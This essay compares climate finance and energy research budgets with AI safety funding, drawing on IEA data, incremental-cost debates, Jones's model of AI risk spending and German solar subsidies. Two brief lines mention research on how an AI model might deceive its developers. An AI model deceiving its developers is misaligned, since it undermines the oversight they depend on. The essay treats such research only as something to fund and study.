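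Adding government, corporate and venture capital funding gives about $242 billion, or 12% of the climate finance total. The IEA advises caution about such sums, mainly because they treat all research money alike. Governments and venture capitalists fund the riskiest and potentially most disruptive work, while companies spend most of their research money on fixing problems in existing products and making small improvements. The sum may also count some money twice, because data for Chinese state-owned companies can appear under both government and corporate research.

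| Research counted | Approximate yearly amount | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Public, low-emission, without nuclear | $32 billion | Assumes the nuclear share is the same worldwide |
| Public, low-emission | $43 billion | Includes some demonstration and deployment |
| All public energy research | $55 billion | Includes fossil fuels |
| Corporate energy research | $160 billion | No low-emission share; rests on assumptions about each company |
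| Energy venture capital | $27 billion | Partly pays for factories and business costs |

Which of these amounts to use depends on why someone is comparing research. If the reason is that research produces knowledge everyone can use, public research spending fits best. Companies patent their discoveries or keep them secret, and a small improvement to one firm's heat pump may help nobody else.

But if the reason is that earlier work uses up the best opportunities, company research has to count too. Once a battery manufacturer has solved a problem, a donor gains little by paying a university to solve it again, even if the manufacturer keeps the patent. A university may still repeat work that a company has kept secret, which weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. Neglectedness depends on how far the best opportunities have been used up, so $43 billion is probably too low for measuring it,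 and the relevant figure lies between $43 billion and $242 billion. A comparison that includes company research on climate should also include AI companies' safety research.

### Deployment money inside the research figures

The research figures include some deployment money, even though the point of comparing research budgets is to exclude it. They cover demonstration plants, and a recent revision added money for factories and even for future output.

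The IEA raised its 2023 entry for the EU's own budget, which is separate from those of its member countries, from $2.9 billion to $9.2 billion after the European Commission supplied new data. The $6.3 billion increase, more than a tenth of the world total, has three sources.

- The entry now includes the EU's full contribution to research connected with ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France.
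- It includes the EU's share of a hydrogen research partnership, which varies between about $50 million and $230 million a year.
- It includes awards from the EU Innovation Fund, which supports the first large projects of their kind, including factories for early commercial products and payments for hydrogen that companies have yet to produce.

The first two are research by almost any definition. The Innovation Fund awards are harder to classify. The owner of a factory that makes an early commercial product may learn a lot from it, but the OECD's rules normally exclude tooling up a factory from research and development. A payment for each unit of hydrogen produced resembles a feed-in tariff, which Climate Policy Initiative leaves out of climate finance. The agency counts such payments as public research, though it acknowledges that awards like these differ from the grants for experiments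 and development that make up most of its data.

The published figures do not show how much of the increase came from each source. The IEA puts the Innovation Fund's 2023 awards to demonstration projects at $9 billion, which is hard to reconcile with a total of $9.2 billion that also covers fusion and the EU's ordinary research programmes. The awards may appear under more than one year or be defined differently in the two passages.

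According to the notes to the IEA database, the EU assigns a project's whole budget to the year of its call for proposals, even if the work lasts many years. A factory that wins an award in a 2023 call may receive most of its money much later. Part of the 2023 peak in public energy research was therefore money announced that year but not yet spent.

Removing demonstration projects would make the figures cleaner. The database has separate categories for research and demonstration, but not every country can split its spending between them. Spain reports some demonstration money together with research, while two Turkish agencies leave demonstration out. A world total without demonstration would therefore need further estimates on top of those for China and the United States.

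#### Public support that the figures leave out

The figures also leave out some public support for research: loans, loan guarantees and most tax breaks. Governments use loans and guarantees especially for the first commercial plant of a new type, which is often too risky for a bank and too expensive for a research grant. The IEA says these forms of support, together with others such as promises to buy a plant's output, amount to billions of dollars a year.

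How a government funds a project can determine whether the project counts in research figures. If a government gives a company $100 million towards an experimental steel plant, the full amount can be included, but if it guarantees a $100 million bank loan for the same plant, none of it is, even though the government may end up repaying most of the loan.

Tax breaks are probably the larger omission. Many governments let companies deduct extra research costs from their taxes. According to the IEA, these tax breaks make up, on average, more than half of government support for business research in EU and OECD countries. In China, they came to nearly five times direct research spending in 2023. These figures cover all industries, and most tax breaks are open to every kind of research, so nobody knows how much of the money supports energy research. South Korea is an exception. It offers a credit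 of up to 50% for research on hydrogen, batteries and electric vehicles, compared with 25% for ordinary research.

Adding tax breaks to the public figure can count the same money twice. If a company spends $100 million on research and gets a $25 million tax credit, its accounts still normally show $100 million of research. Adding the credit would bring the total to $125 million, though only $100 million was spent on research. The credit matters when measuring how much governments contribute, but not when adding public and corporate research together.

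The narrow comparison still holds despite these gaps and leaks. The EU revision is large for one entry but changes the world total by about a tenth, whereas including company research changes it by a factor of four. Defenders of comparing research with research want it to exclude deployment completely, but because of these gaps and leaks it does not. A stricter count would use only early-stage grants, but it cannot be made from the published figures.

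### What energy research misses

Energy research is only part of climate research. The IEA database's classification covers 292 technologies and categories, from conventional oil production and nuclear waste to heat pumps and data centres, but none is for climate science or for research on adapting to droughts, floods and heat. The database may still include a little of this research. Austria's submission, for example, covers a programme called Austrian Climate Research.

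The classification also covers little research on emissions that do not come from energy. It has a class for energy use in farming and forestry and another for methane from fossil fuels, but none for methane from cattle or rice fields. It therefore includes research on heat pumps but excludes research on cattle feed that reduces methane, even though the feed research may help the climate as much.

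A fair comparison includes climate science because much AI safety research is also about understanding the danger. AI safety researchers study how an AI model might deceive its developers, just as climate scientists study how ice sheets might collapse, and neither kind of study reduces the risk by itself. Counting this AI research but not climate science would make climate research look smaller than it is.

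Neither field has an obvious boundary. Satellites that measure ocean temperatures serve weather forecasters as well as climate scientists, and a plant breeder who develops drought-resistant wheat may be responding to droughts that farmers already faced. Counting all such work in full would include a good deal that governments would pay for without climate change, but much of the relevant work would be missed if only projects with "climate" in the title were counted.

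The $43 billion figure for public low-emission research excludes climate science and adaptation research. If these cost $10 billion a year, a number chosen only for illustration, including them would raise the total to $53 billion. Doubling the original figure would take another $43 billion. Even then, public climate research would be less than a twentieth of climate finance, so the omission matters mainly to people who have already decided to compare research budgets.

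Research budgets for climate and AI safety also leave out some relevant basic research. The IEA estimates that energy receives about 9% of all public and private research money worldwide, but only about 5% of public research money in Europe and the United States. It suggests the public share may be lower because governments put more of their money into basic research. Some of that work, in chemistry or materials science, will eventually improve batteries and solar cells without appearing in an energy budget. AI safety similarly draws on mathematics and computer science that other people paid for.

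### Research that governments fund for other reasons

Governments often have reasons other than climate change for funding energy research. The IEA surveyed more than 270 experts and practitioners, and 80% placed energy security among the three main drivers of energy innovation in 2025. Affordability, greenhouse gas emissions and national economic performance all ranked lower. The respondents do not set government budgets, and someone who put security in the top three could also have included emissions. But the result fits recent policy, much of which aims at competitiveness and secure supplies.

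Governments have funded energy research for reasons other than climate change. Public spending on it was highest as a share of GDP after the oil shocks of the 1970s, when governments wanted to depend less on imported oil and climate change was hardly a political issue. In that decade, about 60% of the money went to nuclear research. Venture capitalists invest mainly for high returns, and the IEA reports that their growing interest in AI, along with higher interest rates, has reduced funding for energy start-ups.

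The $43 billion would shrink by an unknown amount if it included only research that governments or investors funded because of climate change. Most budgets do not record a single motive. A government may fund battery research to create jobs, reduce oil imports and cut emissions, and any division of the money between those aims would be a guess.

A funder's motive is also a poor guide to what research has achieved. A better battery cuts emissions whether the government that funded it was worried about climate change or a foreign rival, and in both cases it leaves later researchers with less to solve. When measuring neglectedness, it therefore makes sense to count research by the technology it improves. Climate Policy Initiative follows a similar rule when it judges projects by what they do.

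Security can also lead governments to support fossil fuels. European governments funded early design and testing of floating plants that liquefy natural gas, which the IEA counts among the successes of public energy research. It expects these plants to provide more than an eighth of the world's liquefied gas capacity by 2030. The 78% low-emission share should exclude such work, which is a good reason to start from $43 billion instead of $55 billion.

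Motives still help predict where the money will go next. A government that cares mainly about security may prefer research on mining technology or new reactors to research on cheaper solar panels, and may cut a programme once the threat to its supplies has passed. US federal spending on energy research fell 8% in 2025 as the government reviewed its priorities. A donor who expects such cuts could reasonably treat clean-energy research as more neglected than it looks from this year's budget.

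## Counting only money spent because of the risk, or relative to need

Comparisons of total finance and of research budgets both count money by what it pays for. Some critics would rather count it by why people spend it. A family may choose an electric car because it is quiet and cheap to run, without considering the climate, so the purchase is poor evidence that society takes climate change seriously. Other critics care more about how much money a field still needs than about how much it receives.

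### The extra cost of an electric car

Suppose an electric car costs $35,000 and the petrol car the buyer would otherwise have chosen costs $32,000. The purchase adds $35,000 to climate finance, but the buyer spent only $3,000 more than they otherwise would have. People who want to count only money spent because of the risk would count this $3,000, which is called the incremental cost. If the price of the electric car later falls to $31,000, the incremental cost becomes minus $1,000, and the purchase no longer counts as climate effort by this measure.

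Counting this way would make the climate total far smaller. Battery-electric vehicles accounted for about $400 billion of climate finance in 2024. If all of it had been spent on cars like the one in the example, only about $34 billion would count. The total for renewable power might shrink even more. Abraham and colleagues report that falling costs have made most new large renewable plants cheaper than new fossil-fuel plants, so much of the $540 billion spent on large solar plants and onshore wind farms might not count.

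Under the same test, a grant to study deception in AI models would count, but work a company would do anyway to make its product reliable enough to sell would not.

A more formal version of this idea is the incremental investment cost, which *What is climate finance?* (Falconer and Stadelmann, 2014) defines as the difference between the cost of building a low-carbon project and that of a comparable high-carbon one. For adaptation, the comparison is with what people would have built without man-made climate change. If a town builds a $14 million sea wall where a $10 million wall would have been enough without rising seas, the incremental cost is $4 million.

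This definition covers only construction, so it leaves out the savings from wind and solar plants, which cost a lot to build but little to run. Suppose a solar plant costs $100 million to build and $10 million to run over its life, while a gas plant that produces the same electricity costs $60 million to build and $70 million to fuel and run. The solar plant's incremental investment cost is $40 million, but it is $20 million cheaper over its whole life. Anyone counting only extra costs has to choose first which of these two figures to use.

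Falconer and Stadelmann also describe a "viability gap", the amount by which a project's total costs exceed its revenues. Governments can close the gap with a feed-in tariff, which raises revenue, or with a grant or cheap loan, which reduces costs. To find the full incremental cost of climate policy, they add to this gap what governments spend on training officials, writing and enforcing climate laws, checking emissions and building demonstration projects. This method would count the part of a wind farm's feed-in tariff above the market price, but not most of the cost of the farm itself. Climate Policy Initiative's total instead includes most of the farm's cost and excludes the above-market part of the tariff.

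Falconer and Stadelmann explain that the organisation counts the full cost because it wants to track how much climate investment is taking place, not how much exceeds "a hypothetical higher carbon alternative". Someone who wants to know whether the world is building enough wind farms needs the full cost. But people who cite the total as a measure of society's concern about climate change are using it in a way its compilers did not intend.

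### 80,000 Hours' tenfold discount

80,000 Hours once used a rough version of this approach in a profile of the extreme risks of climate change, which it introduced in *New report* (2016). Martin Hare Robertson's critique of the profile, *Updated Climate Change Problem Profile* (2019), preserves its estimate of spending. 80,000 Hours thought that the world probably spent $100 billion to $1,000 billion a year on preventing climate change. It reduced this to an "effective" $10 billion to $100 billion because people would have spent much of the money anyway, much of it did not target extreme risks, and much of it was used poorly.

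Only the first reason concerns incremental cost. The second is weaker than it looks, because the same profile noted that cutting emissions reduces the risk of extreme warming more than proportionally. It concluded that most climate funding was already going to "a quite reasonable strategy" for dealing with extreme risks. The third could apply to any field. AI safety funders also back projects that fail, and if both fields waste half their money, the ratio between them stays the same.

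The factor of ten looks like a round guess. If the three reasons contributed equally, each would leave about 46% of the money, since 0.46 × 0.46 × 0.46 is roughly 0.1. Someone who accepted only the first reason would then reduce today's $2 trillion to about $930 billion, instead of the $200 billion the full discount gives. The original range also spanned a factor of ten, so the discount was no larger than the uncertainty in the figure it corrected.

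80,000 Hours seems to have dropped the discount later. Its newer profile, *Climate change*, rates neglectedness using the full figure of over $640 billion a year. 80,000 Hours still thinks the money may miss important things, but now treats this as an opportunity, because persuading governments and companies to move a small share of such large sums to a neglected technology could do a great deal of good. Looking closely at parts of the field is a more sensible response to poor allocation than discounting money that is still being spent.

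### Philanthropy against philanthropy

Counting only gifts is another way to isolate money spent because of the risk. A donor to a climate charity gets neither a car nor an investment return, so concern about the climate is very probably the main motive. Counting only gifts also compares the same kind of money on both sides, since philanthropists have paid for much of the visible work on AI safety.

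According to ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026), foundations and individuals gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion to reduce emissions in 2024. This was less than 1% of climate finance and about 2.1% of philanthropic giving worldwide, a share that had never passed 2% before. Helen Mountford says in a conversation on the Packard Foundation's website that foundations supplied $6 billion. That leaves $5.7 billion to $12.4 billion from individuals, which is presumably where most of the uncertainty lies.

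If AI safety grants came to $400 million in 2025, a figure chosen only as an example, climate philanthropy was 29 to 46 times as large. On the same assumption, climate giving by foundations alone was 15 times as large as AI safety grants, and total climate finance was about 5,000 times as large.

The gap in giving has probably narrowed. The newer 80,000 Hours profile puts climate philanthropy at $5 billion to $10 billion a year and all spending on reducing risks from AI at $10 million to $50 million, so climate philanthropy was then between 100 and 1,000 times as large. Since then, climate giving has roughly doubled, but AI safety funding has grown many times over.

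Some government money also has a stated climate purpose. The same profile reports about $23 billion of climate spending in the US federal budget for 2021 and about £4 billion in the British budget for 2021–22. Adding such sums to the gifts would measure deliberate effort more fully, though a government that wants to look green has an incentive to count too much of its spending as climate spending.

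Comparing only philanthropic spending can mislead, because donors often leave a problem once governments or businesses take it up. If a government paid for every childhood vaccination, gifts for vaccination might fall to almost nothing, and comparing gifts would make vaccination look more neglected than before. Climate change has moved in this direction, since banks, companies and households now pay for most of the equipment that cuts emissions. Comparing gifts is therefore most useful to donors looking for work that nobody else will fund, such as some kinds of advocacy.

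### What people would have bought instead

Incremental cost depends on what the buyer would have done otherwise. The buyer in the example might have bought a $32,000 petrol car, bought a used car for $20,000, or kept taking the bus. The incremental cost would be $3,000, $15,000 or $35,000, respectively. Nobody can observe which of these would have happened, and many buyers could not say themselves.

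Climate negotiators face a related problem with promises of "additional" money, which usually means money on top of existing aid. The World Resources Institute's *Why Is Climate Finance So Hard to Define?* reports little agreement on which money qualifies, and even less on how to measure it.

Measured effort also depends on how negative costs are counted. Suppose half of all electric cars cost $3,000 more than the alternative and the other half cost $3,000 less. If the savings offset the extra costs, measured effort is zero. If purchases that save money count as zero, the average effort is $1,500 per car. Under the first rule, a country's measured effort could fall below zero while it was replacing its petrol cars faster than ever.

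A more serious problem is that a successful policy can reduce incremental cost to zero, so counting only that cost can leave out most of the policy's effect. Suppose a country's first 100,000 electric cars each cost $10,000 more than a petrol car, a total of $1 billion extra. Manufacturers learn from building them, prices fall, and the next ten million cars cost no more than petrol ones. Nearly all of the fall in emissions comes from those ten million cars, but their incremental cost is zero. Something like this has happened with renewable power, which Abraham and colleagues say became competitive because of early policy support and investment.

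Zero is a reasonable answer to the question of how much society is sacrificing this year. It is a poor guide to how much an extra dollar would achieve, because the number of petrol cars still on the road is the same whatever people's reasons were for buying electric ones.

Defenders of incremental cost can fairly reply that forecasts of future warming already account for cheap electric cars and solar panels. 80,000 Hours ranked climate change lower partly because it came to expect less extreme warming. If it also counts every one of those cars as climate spending, the same purchases may weaken the case for climate work twice, by making the problem look both smaller and more crowded. The only way to avoid this is to credit the spending with the progress it buys, which people who quote only the $2 trillion figure rarely do.

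### Measuring spending against need

Other critics would divide the money a field receives by the amount its problem requires. Hare Robertson gives the example of two problems that would cost $100 and $200 to solve completely. If each has received $50 so far, he argues, they are not equally neglected, because the second is much further from a solution.

Spending on climate change is large but falls far short of the estimated need. Abraham and colleagues put the minimum need at $6.2 trillion a year on average from 2031 to 2035, the lowest figure among the scenarios they collected for limiting warming to 1.5°C. About $1.9 trillion was spent on cutting emissions in 2024. The average scenario requires $7.8 trillion a year up to 2030, $9 trillion a year from 2031 to 2035, and $9.6 trillion a year from 2036 to 2050. The 2024 spending is therefore between a fifth and a third of the need, depending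 on the scenario and the period.

Spending would catch up in 2033, at $6.2 trillion, if it kept growing at its average rate since 2019, about 15% a year. At the most recent rate, about 7%, it would take ten years longer.

Public spending on energy research also falls short, at less than half of the IEA's target of 0.1% of GDP. It is still closer to its target than total climate investment is. But the research target reflects past budgets, while the investment target comes from models of the investment needed to meet a temperature goal.

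Estimates of need also vary widely. Hare Robertson used a list of 80 measures from Project Drawdown, a research project on climate solutions. Together they would cost $29.6 trillion between 2020 and 2050, or about $1 trillion a year, and avoid 1,034 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. That is nearly all of the 1,110 billion tonnes the world would emit over those 30 years if emissions stayed at their 2018 level. The annual cost is roughly a sixth of the minimum that Abraham and colleagues now give. Some of the difference may arise because one estimate counts extra costs and the other counts full costs. Someone using the older figure might conclude that climate finance had already passed the level required.

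### Jones's estimate for AI

AI safety has no equivalent of the 1.5°C target, so nobody can estimate need by adding up the cost of the measures required to meet one. The best-developed estimate, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), is based on how much people should be willing to pay to reduce the risk, as an economist's estimate for road safety would be. American government agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. By that standard, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American GDP per head.

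In Jones's model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. The risk arrives once, at the end of a period of about ten years, and falls as people spend more. Spending is at its best level when the last dollar spent on safety does as much good as a dollar of consumption. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, this condition becomes

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*

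Here *δ* is the probability of extinction, *V* is the value of a person's remaining life divided by one year's consumption, and *η* measures how well spending works. If everyone spends 1% more, the risk falls by *η* per cent of its current level. Jones first tries values he considers cautious: 0.01 for *η*, 1% for *δ* and 180 for *V*, which is $10 million divided by the average American's yearly consumption of $56,000. Multiplying them gives roughly 1.8% of GDP.

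His full model assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. It gives no weight to future generations. Under these assumptions, the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, or about $13,000 a year for each American, which would reduce the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

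| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk is 2% instead of 1% | 23.2% |
| Risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Risk is 0.1% | 0% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk, not half | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The risk arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation, as large as today's population, also counts | 29.5% |

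Jones also ran the model ten million times with values drawn at random, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The average result was 8.1% of GDP. About 65% of the runs gave at least 1% of GDP, but a third of all runs gave zero, mostly because the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it. Jones told Gilson (2026) that he could not say exactly what the right number was.

Suppose AI safety needed even 1% of American GDP, or about $290 billion a year. Current AI safety grants would cover well under 1% of that need, while climate change receives at least a fifth of what it needs. Counting AI companies' internal spending would raise the AI share, but that spending would have to be enormous to close the gap.

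#### A disputed probability

The estimate of how much spending AI risk needs depends on a probability nobody can measure. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question, so his figure of 1% is comparatively low. But no AI system has ever caused a catastrophe of this kind, so researchers can't check their estimates against past cases as road engineers can. Drawing the risk at random from 0% to 2% doesn't solve this problem, because that range already assumes an average risk of 1%.

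Only the average risk matters in Jones's model, so uncertainty alone does not defeat the argument. Someone who sees a one-in-ten chance that the risk is 5%, and a nine-in-ten chance that it is zero, has an average risk of 0.5%. With Jones's other assumptions, they should support spending 8.3% of GDP. If they instead put the chance of a 5% risk at one in fifty, their average risk is 0.1% and they should support spending nothing. The cut-off is somewhere between a quarter and a third of 1%, depending on whether one uses Jones's full formula or his approximation. Sceptics therefore have to defend an average below that level, not just point out that experts disagree.

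The effect of money on the risk is just as uncertain and gets less attention. There is no evidence that a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, or any other particular share. The model also rules out the possibility that spending increases the risk, although some safety work could help companies build dangerous systems sooner.

Jones supports his figures with the example of Covid-19, when Americans lost nearly 4% of GDP by cutting back economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He admits that few people think 4% was the ideal amount, but the example shows that he counts consumption people give up as spending. His 15.8% is therefore not a research budget and is not comparable to the IEA's target for energy research.

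### Why a large need can go with a small return

The needs of the two fields are not comparable, because the climate figure is the cost of reaching a target and the AI figure comes from weighing costs against lives. Jones notes that his method would also work for climate change. 80,000 Hours guesses that climate change contributes roughly a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction, mostly by making wars and other disasters more likely. At that level of risk, and with his other baseline values, Jones's model gives a climate need of zero. Climate change does most of its harm without causing extinction, so this result would be an absurd basis for climate policy, but it shows how much the gap between the two fields depends on defining need differently for each.

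Even if needs were calculated in the same way, they would not show where an extra dollar achieves most. In Hare Robertson's example, one problem takes $100 to solve and the other takes $200, and each has received $50, so one more dollar increases the resources of either by 2%. If every dollar contributes equally, that dollar solves 1% of the first problem but only 0.5% of the second. If solving either problem would do the same amount of good, the dollar does twice as much good on the first, even though the second is further from what it needs.

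A commenter on his essay made this objection in general terms. Effective altruists multiply scale, tractability and neglectedness because the product is the good done per extra dollar:

(good done ÷ share of problem solved) × (share solved ÷ percentage rise in resources) × (percentage rise in resources ÷ extra dollar)

The last part is neglectedness, and it depends only on current resources. A problem that is expensive to solve already gets a low value in the middle part, tractability, because a given rise in resources solves less of it. Giving it a high neglectedness score because it is expensive would undo that, and the product would no longer measure good done per dollar. The commenter said that this takes the cost out of cost-effectiveness. Hare Robertson replied that he still cared about the good done per unit of effort but did not believe that climate work had reached saturation. He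 may well be right, but that claim belongs in the estimate of tractability.

In Jones's model of AI risk, the need for spending can also shrink as the case for giving the next dollar becomes stronger. If spending a year's GDP removed 80% of the removable risk instead of half, early dollars would do more than twice as much good. Yet the best level of spending would fall from 15.8% to 12.5% of GDP, because people could remove more of the risk for less money.

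The return on that next dollar is also modest. In Jones's approximation, the first dollar spent on AI safety brings benefits worth about three dollars, and raising spending from nothing to 1% of GDP reduces the effect of a further dollar by only about 7%. In the logarithmic model behind most claims about neglectedness, raising a field's resources from $400 million to $290 billion would make a further dollar about 700 times less effective. Anyone who cites Jones to show that AI safety is underfunded, and the logarithmic model to show that an extra dollar there does far more good than elsewhere, is relying on incompatible assumptions about how quickly returns fall as spending grows.

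## Deployment subsidies as climate effort

The most serious objection to comparing only research budgets is that it ignores subsidies for installing clean technology. Governments paid many of these subsidies largely because of climate change, and the payments also made the technology cheaper for later buyers, much as research does. *The two faces of market support* (Hoppmann, Peters and colleagues, 2013) reports that in Germany around 2010, public support for deployment was about 40 times direct public support for research.

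The climate finance total doesn't show the subsidies separately either. It includes the full price of a solar farm but leaves out the feed-in tariff that repays it, so a reader can't tell how much of the spending was for the sake of the climate.

### How buying a technology makes it cheaper

Companies usually get better at making a product as they make more of it. Economists describe this with a learning curve:

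*C* = *C*<sub>0</sub>(*Q*/*Q*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>−*b*</sup>

*Q* is the total amount ever built, *C* is the cost of the next unit, and *C*<sub>0</sub> is what a unit cost when the total was *Q*<sub>0</sub>. Each doubling of *Q* multiplies the cost by 2<sup>−*b*</sup>, so the exponent *b* sets how quickly the cost falls. *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules* (Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik, 2018) cites earlier work that found the cost of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of *Q* since the 1970s. A fall of 20% means 2<sup>−*b*</sup> is 0.8, so *b* is about 0.32.

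Suppose a new kind of power plant costs $100 million per gigawatt once the first gigawatt has been built, and a fossil-fuel plant always costs $50 million per gigawatt. (These are round numbers, far below real prices.) If the new plant's cost falls 20% with each doubling of the total capacity built, it matches the fossil-fuel plant's when that total reaches 2<sup>1/*b*</sup>, or about 8.6 gigawatts. The table adds up what buyers spend up to that point.

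| Total built, gigawatts | Cost of the next gigawatt | Spent since the first gigawatt | Premium over the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 million | $0 | $0 |
| 2 | $80 million | $88 million | $38 million |
| 4 | $64 million | $230 million | $80 million |
| 8.6 | $50 million | $487 million | $107 million |

These plants cost $487 million. Buyers who only wanted cheap electricity would have chosen the rival and spent $380 million on the same capacity. A deployment subsidy can cover the $107 million difference. A total of climate finance would include the full $487 million, but a research budget would include none of it, even though the cost of the technology has halved.

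Later buyers gain from this without paying for it. If the learning curve continues and the rival's price stays the same, their savings will equal the original $107 million once the total capacity built reaches about 22 gigawatts. After that, the world is better off financially than if nobody had bought the early plants.

The result is very sensitive to the learning rate. If costs fell by only 10% per doubling, the new plant would not match its rival's cost until the total reached about 96 gigawatts, and the premium would be $789 million. A government that starts such a programme can't know in advance which premium it will pay.

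A learning curve is also only a correlation. Costs fall as production grows, but production also grows because costs fall, and laboratory research can make a product cheaper before production grows. Gerarden (2022), in *Demanding Innovation*, points out that studies using these curves cannot separate progress caused by a larger market from progress that would have happened anyway. Better evidence has to come from how particular technologies became cheaper, and researchers have studied solar power most closely.

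### Germany's feed-in tariff

Under Germany's Renewable Energy Sources Act (EEG), the owner of a solar roof receives a guaranteed price for the electricity it produces, normally for 20 years. Germany amended the law in 2004, and solar installations rose by almost 300% from the year before. In 2010 the tariff for rooftop systems was up to 38 US cents per kilowatt-hour, and Germans installed about 7,400 megawatts of solar, nearly twice as much as in 2009.

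Hoppmann and colleagues report that Germany was one of the world's two largest solar markets every year from 2004. Germany is not a sunny country, and investors looking for the best sites would have put those panels elsewhere, so the tariff was plainly the reason for most of the sales.

Electricity customers paid for the scheme through a surcharge on their bills until 2022, and the federal budget has paid for it since 2023. The scheme needs €16.152 billion for 2026, according to Netztransparenz's *EEG financing requirements 2026* (2025), a notice on the joint website of the grid operators that run it. That figure covers all supported renewables, before subtracting the €1.586 billion expected to be left in the account.

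That €16 billion corresponds roughly to the $107 million in the example, not the $487 million. Grid operators pay the plant owners and sell the electricity, and the government covers the difference, so the sum is close to a premium over the market price.

Subsidy spending can rise even when nobody builds anything. Suppose a solar panel owner is guaranteed 8 cents and the market price is 5 cents, so the government pays 3. If the market price drops to 3 cents, the government pays 5, two-thirds more, for electricity from the same panels. Cost estimates can therefore be badly wrong. In June 2024, Germany's finance ministry told parliament that it needed nearly €8.8 billion more than planned for that year, according to a written question in the Bundestag.

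#### Old promises and new ones

Much of each year's bill pays for decisions made long ago. The owner of a panel installed in 2010 still receives money in 2026, although any lessons the panel's makers drew from producing it date from 2010. In *Bundeszuschuss zum EEG-Konto nach Bestandsanlagen und Neuanlagen im Agora-Ausbauszenario, 2025 bis 2035* (2025), the think tank Agora Energiewende projects that annual payments will fall from €16.8 billion in 2025 to €6.3 billion in 2035 and total about €132 billion over the eleven years.

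If a government promises a solar farm $5 million a year above the market price for 20 years, the subsidy could be counted as $100 million in the year of the promise or as $5 million in each of the 20 years. Counting it in the year of the promise makes more sense, because panel makers expand their factories in response to new orders, not payments for panels already installed. It would also match how Climate Policy Initiative counts commitments.

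The choice matters more now that Germany plans to withdraw part of its support. *EEG-Novelle 2027 und Netzpaket* (2026), a presentation by the Cologne energy research institute EWI, describes a proposed reform that would abolish the fixed tariff for new plants and end all support for new solar systems of up to 25 kilowatts. New plants that still qualify would get a contract that protects the owner when electricity prices are low and passes revenue above an agreed level to the state.

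The reform was still a draft in July 2026, when Die vier ÜNB (2026), the companies that run Germany's main transmission grids, commented on it. They want to go further and eventually make support independent of how much electricity a plant produces. The research service of the Bundestag (2026) also mentions reports of extensive cuts, starting in 2027, to aid from the government's climate fund. If these plans go ahead, Germany will promise much less to new projects while still paying billions of euros a year for old ones.

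#### Support in other countries

More than 60 countries had feed-in tariffs by 2011. Other countries reduced the purchase price, as the United States did with a tax credit worth 30% of the cost of a solar system. Gerarden cites official figures of $5.3 billion for US federal support for solar in the 2013 budget year, a third of all federal electricity subsidies. State and local support may have been as large in some places.

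The costs of such programmes need to be added together with care. The American credit is paid once, when someone buys the system, whereas a German tariff is paid in small amounts over two decades and depends on the market price. A world total of one year's payments would therefore combine support for new American solar installations with support for German ones built up to two decades earlier.

Even at one dollar per euro, Germany's €16 billion in deployment subsidies would equal more than a third of the $43 billion that governments worldwide spend on low-emission energy research. The same sum is less than 1% of total climate finance. Whether to count deployment subsidies therefore matters mainly when comparing research budgets.

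### What made solar panels cheaper

Kavlak and colleagues tried to find out how much of the fall in solar panel costs came from larger markets, without relying on the learning curve. They studied crystalline silicon panels, the most common kind, which cost $29.07 per watt in 1980, $4.08 in 2001 and $1.08 in 2012 (in 2015 dollars).

They began with an equation for the cost of a panel. It adds the cost of silicon, other materials such as glass, and costs that depend on the size of the factory, such as labour and electricity. It then divides the sum by the panel's power and by the share of production that has no faults. Each part depends on things engineers can measure, such as the thickness of the silicon.

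The harder step was to work out how much each change contributed, because many things changed at once. Using less silicon saves little money if silicon has already become cheap. Kavlak and colleagues therefore calculate the contribution of a variable *z* as

Δ*C*<sub>*z*</sub> = Σ *C̃*<sub>*i*</sub> × ln(*g*<sub>*i*</sub>(*z*<sub>2</sub>) / *g*<sub>*i*</sub>(*z*<sub>1</sub>))

where *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub> are the values at the start and end, *g*<sub>*i*</sub> describes how cost part *i* depends on *z*, and *C̃*<sub>*i*</sub> is an average of that part over the period. To get the average, they divide the change in the cost by the change in its logarithm.

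Rising efficiency accounted for about $6 of the $25 fall in the cost of panels per watt between 1980 and 2001. Efficiency, the share of sunlight that a panel turns into electricity, rose from 8% to 13%. The cost of silicon fell from $10.88 to $0.56 per watt, which gives a logarithmic average of $3.48. The averages for other materials and factory costs are $3.91 and $4.94. All three costs are inversely proportional to efficiency, so its contribution is the sum of the averages, $12.33, multiplied by ln(13/8).

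Finally, they matched each change with a cause. They attributed higher efficiency, larger silicon wafers and lower silicon use to research. They attributed larger factories to economies of scale, and fewer faulty panels to learning by doing, which they define as small improvements from repeating routine production. They split savings on other materials equally between research and scale. The table applies these rules to their figures for each period.

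| Cause | 1980–2001 | 2001–2012 | 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public and private research | 61% | 43% | 59% |
| Economies of scale | 19% | 47% | 22% |
| Learning by doing | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other | 13% | 4% | 12% |

Learning by doing explains only a small part of the fall in solar panel costs that the learning curve describes. Research accounted for most of that fall before 2001, and larger factories contributed about as much as research afterwards. Typical factories grew from making 13 megawatts of panels a year in 2001 to 1,000 megawatts in 2012, and manufacturers would probably not have built such large factories without customers.

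#### How much to credit to subsidies

The data don't separate public from private research, so Kavlak and colleagues assume that companies produced half of the progress from research, roughly in line with their share of spending. They also assume that policies that enlarged the market led to all of the companies' half. Adding economies of scale and learning by doing, they credit these policies with about 60% of the fall in cost from 1980 to 2012. If private research had achieved nothing, which they consider unlikely, the policies' share would still be roughly a third.

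The same assumptions give about 75% for 2001–2012 alone. Germany's tariff was most generous during that period, and more than half of the fall came from larger factories and routine production, which research budgets don't include.

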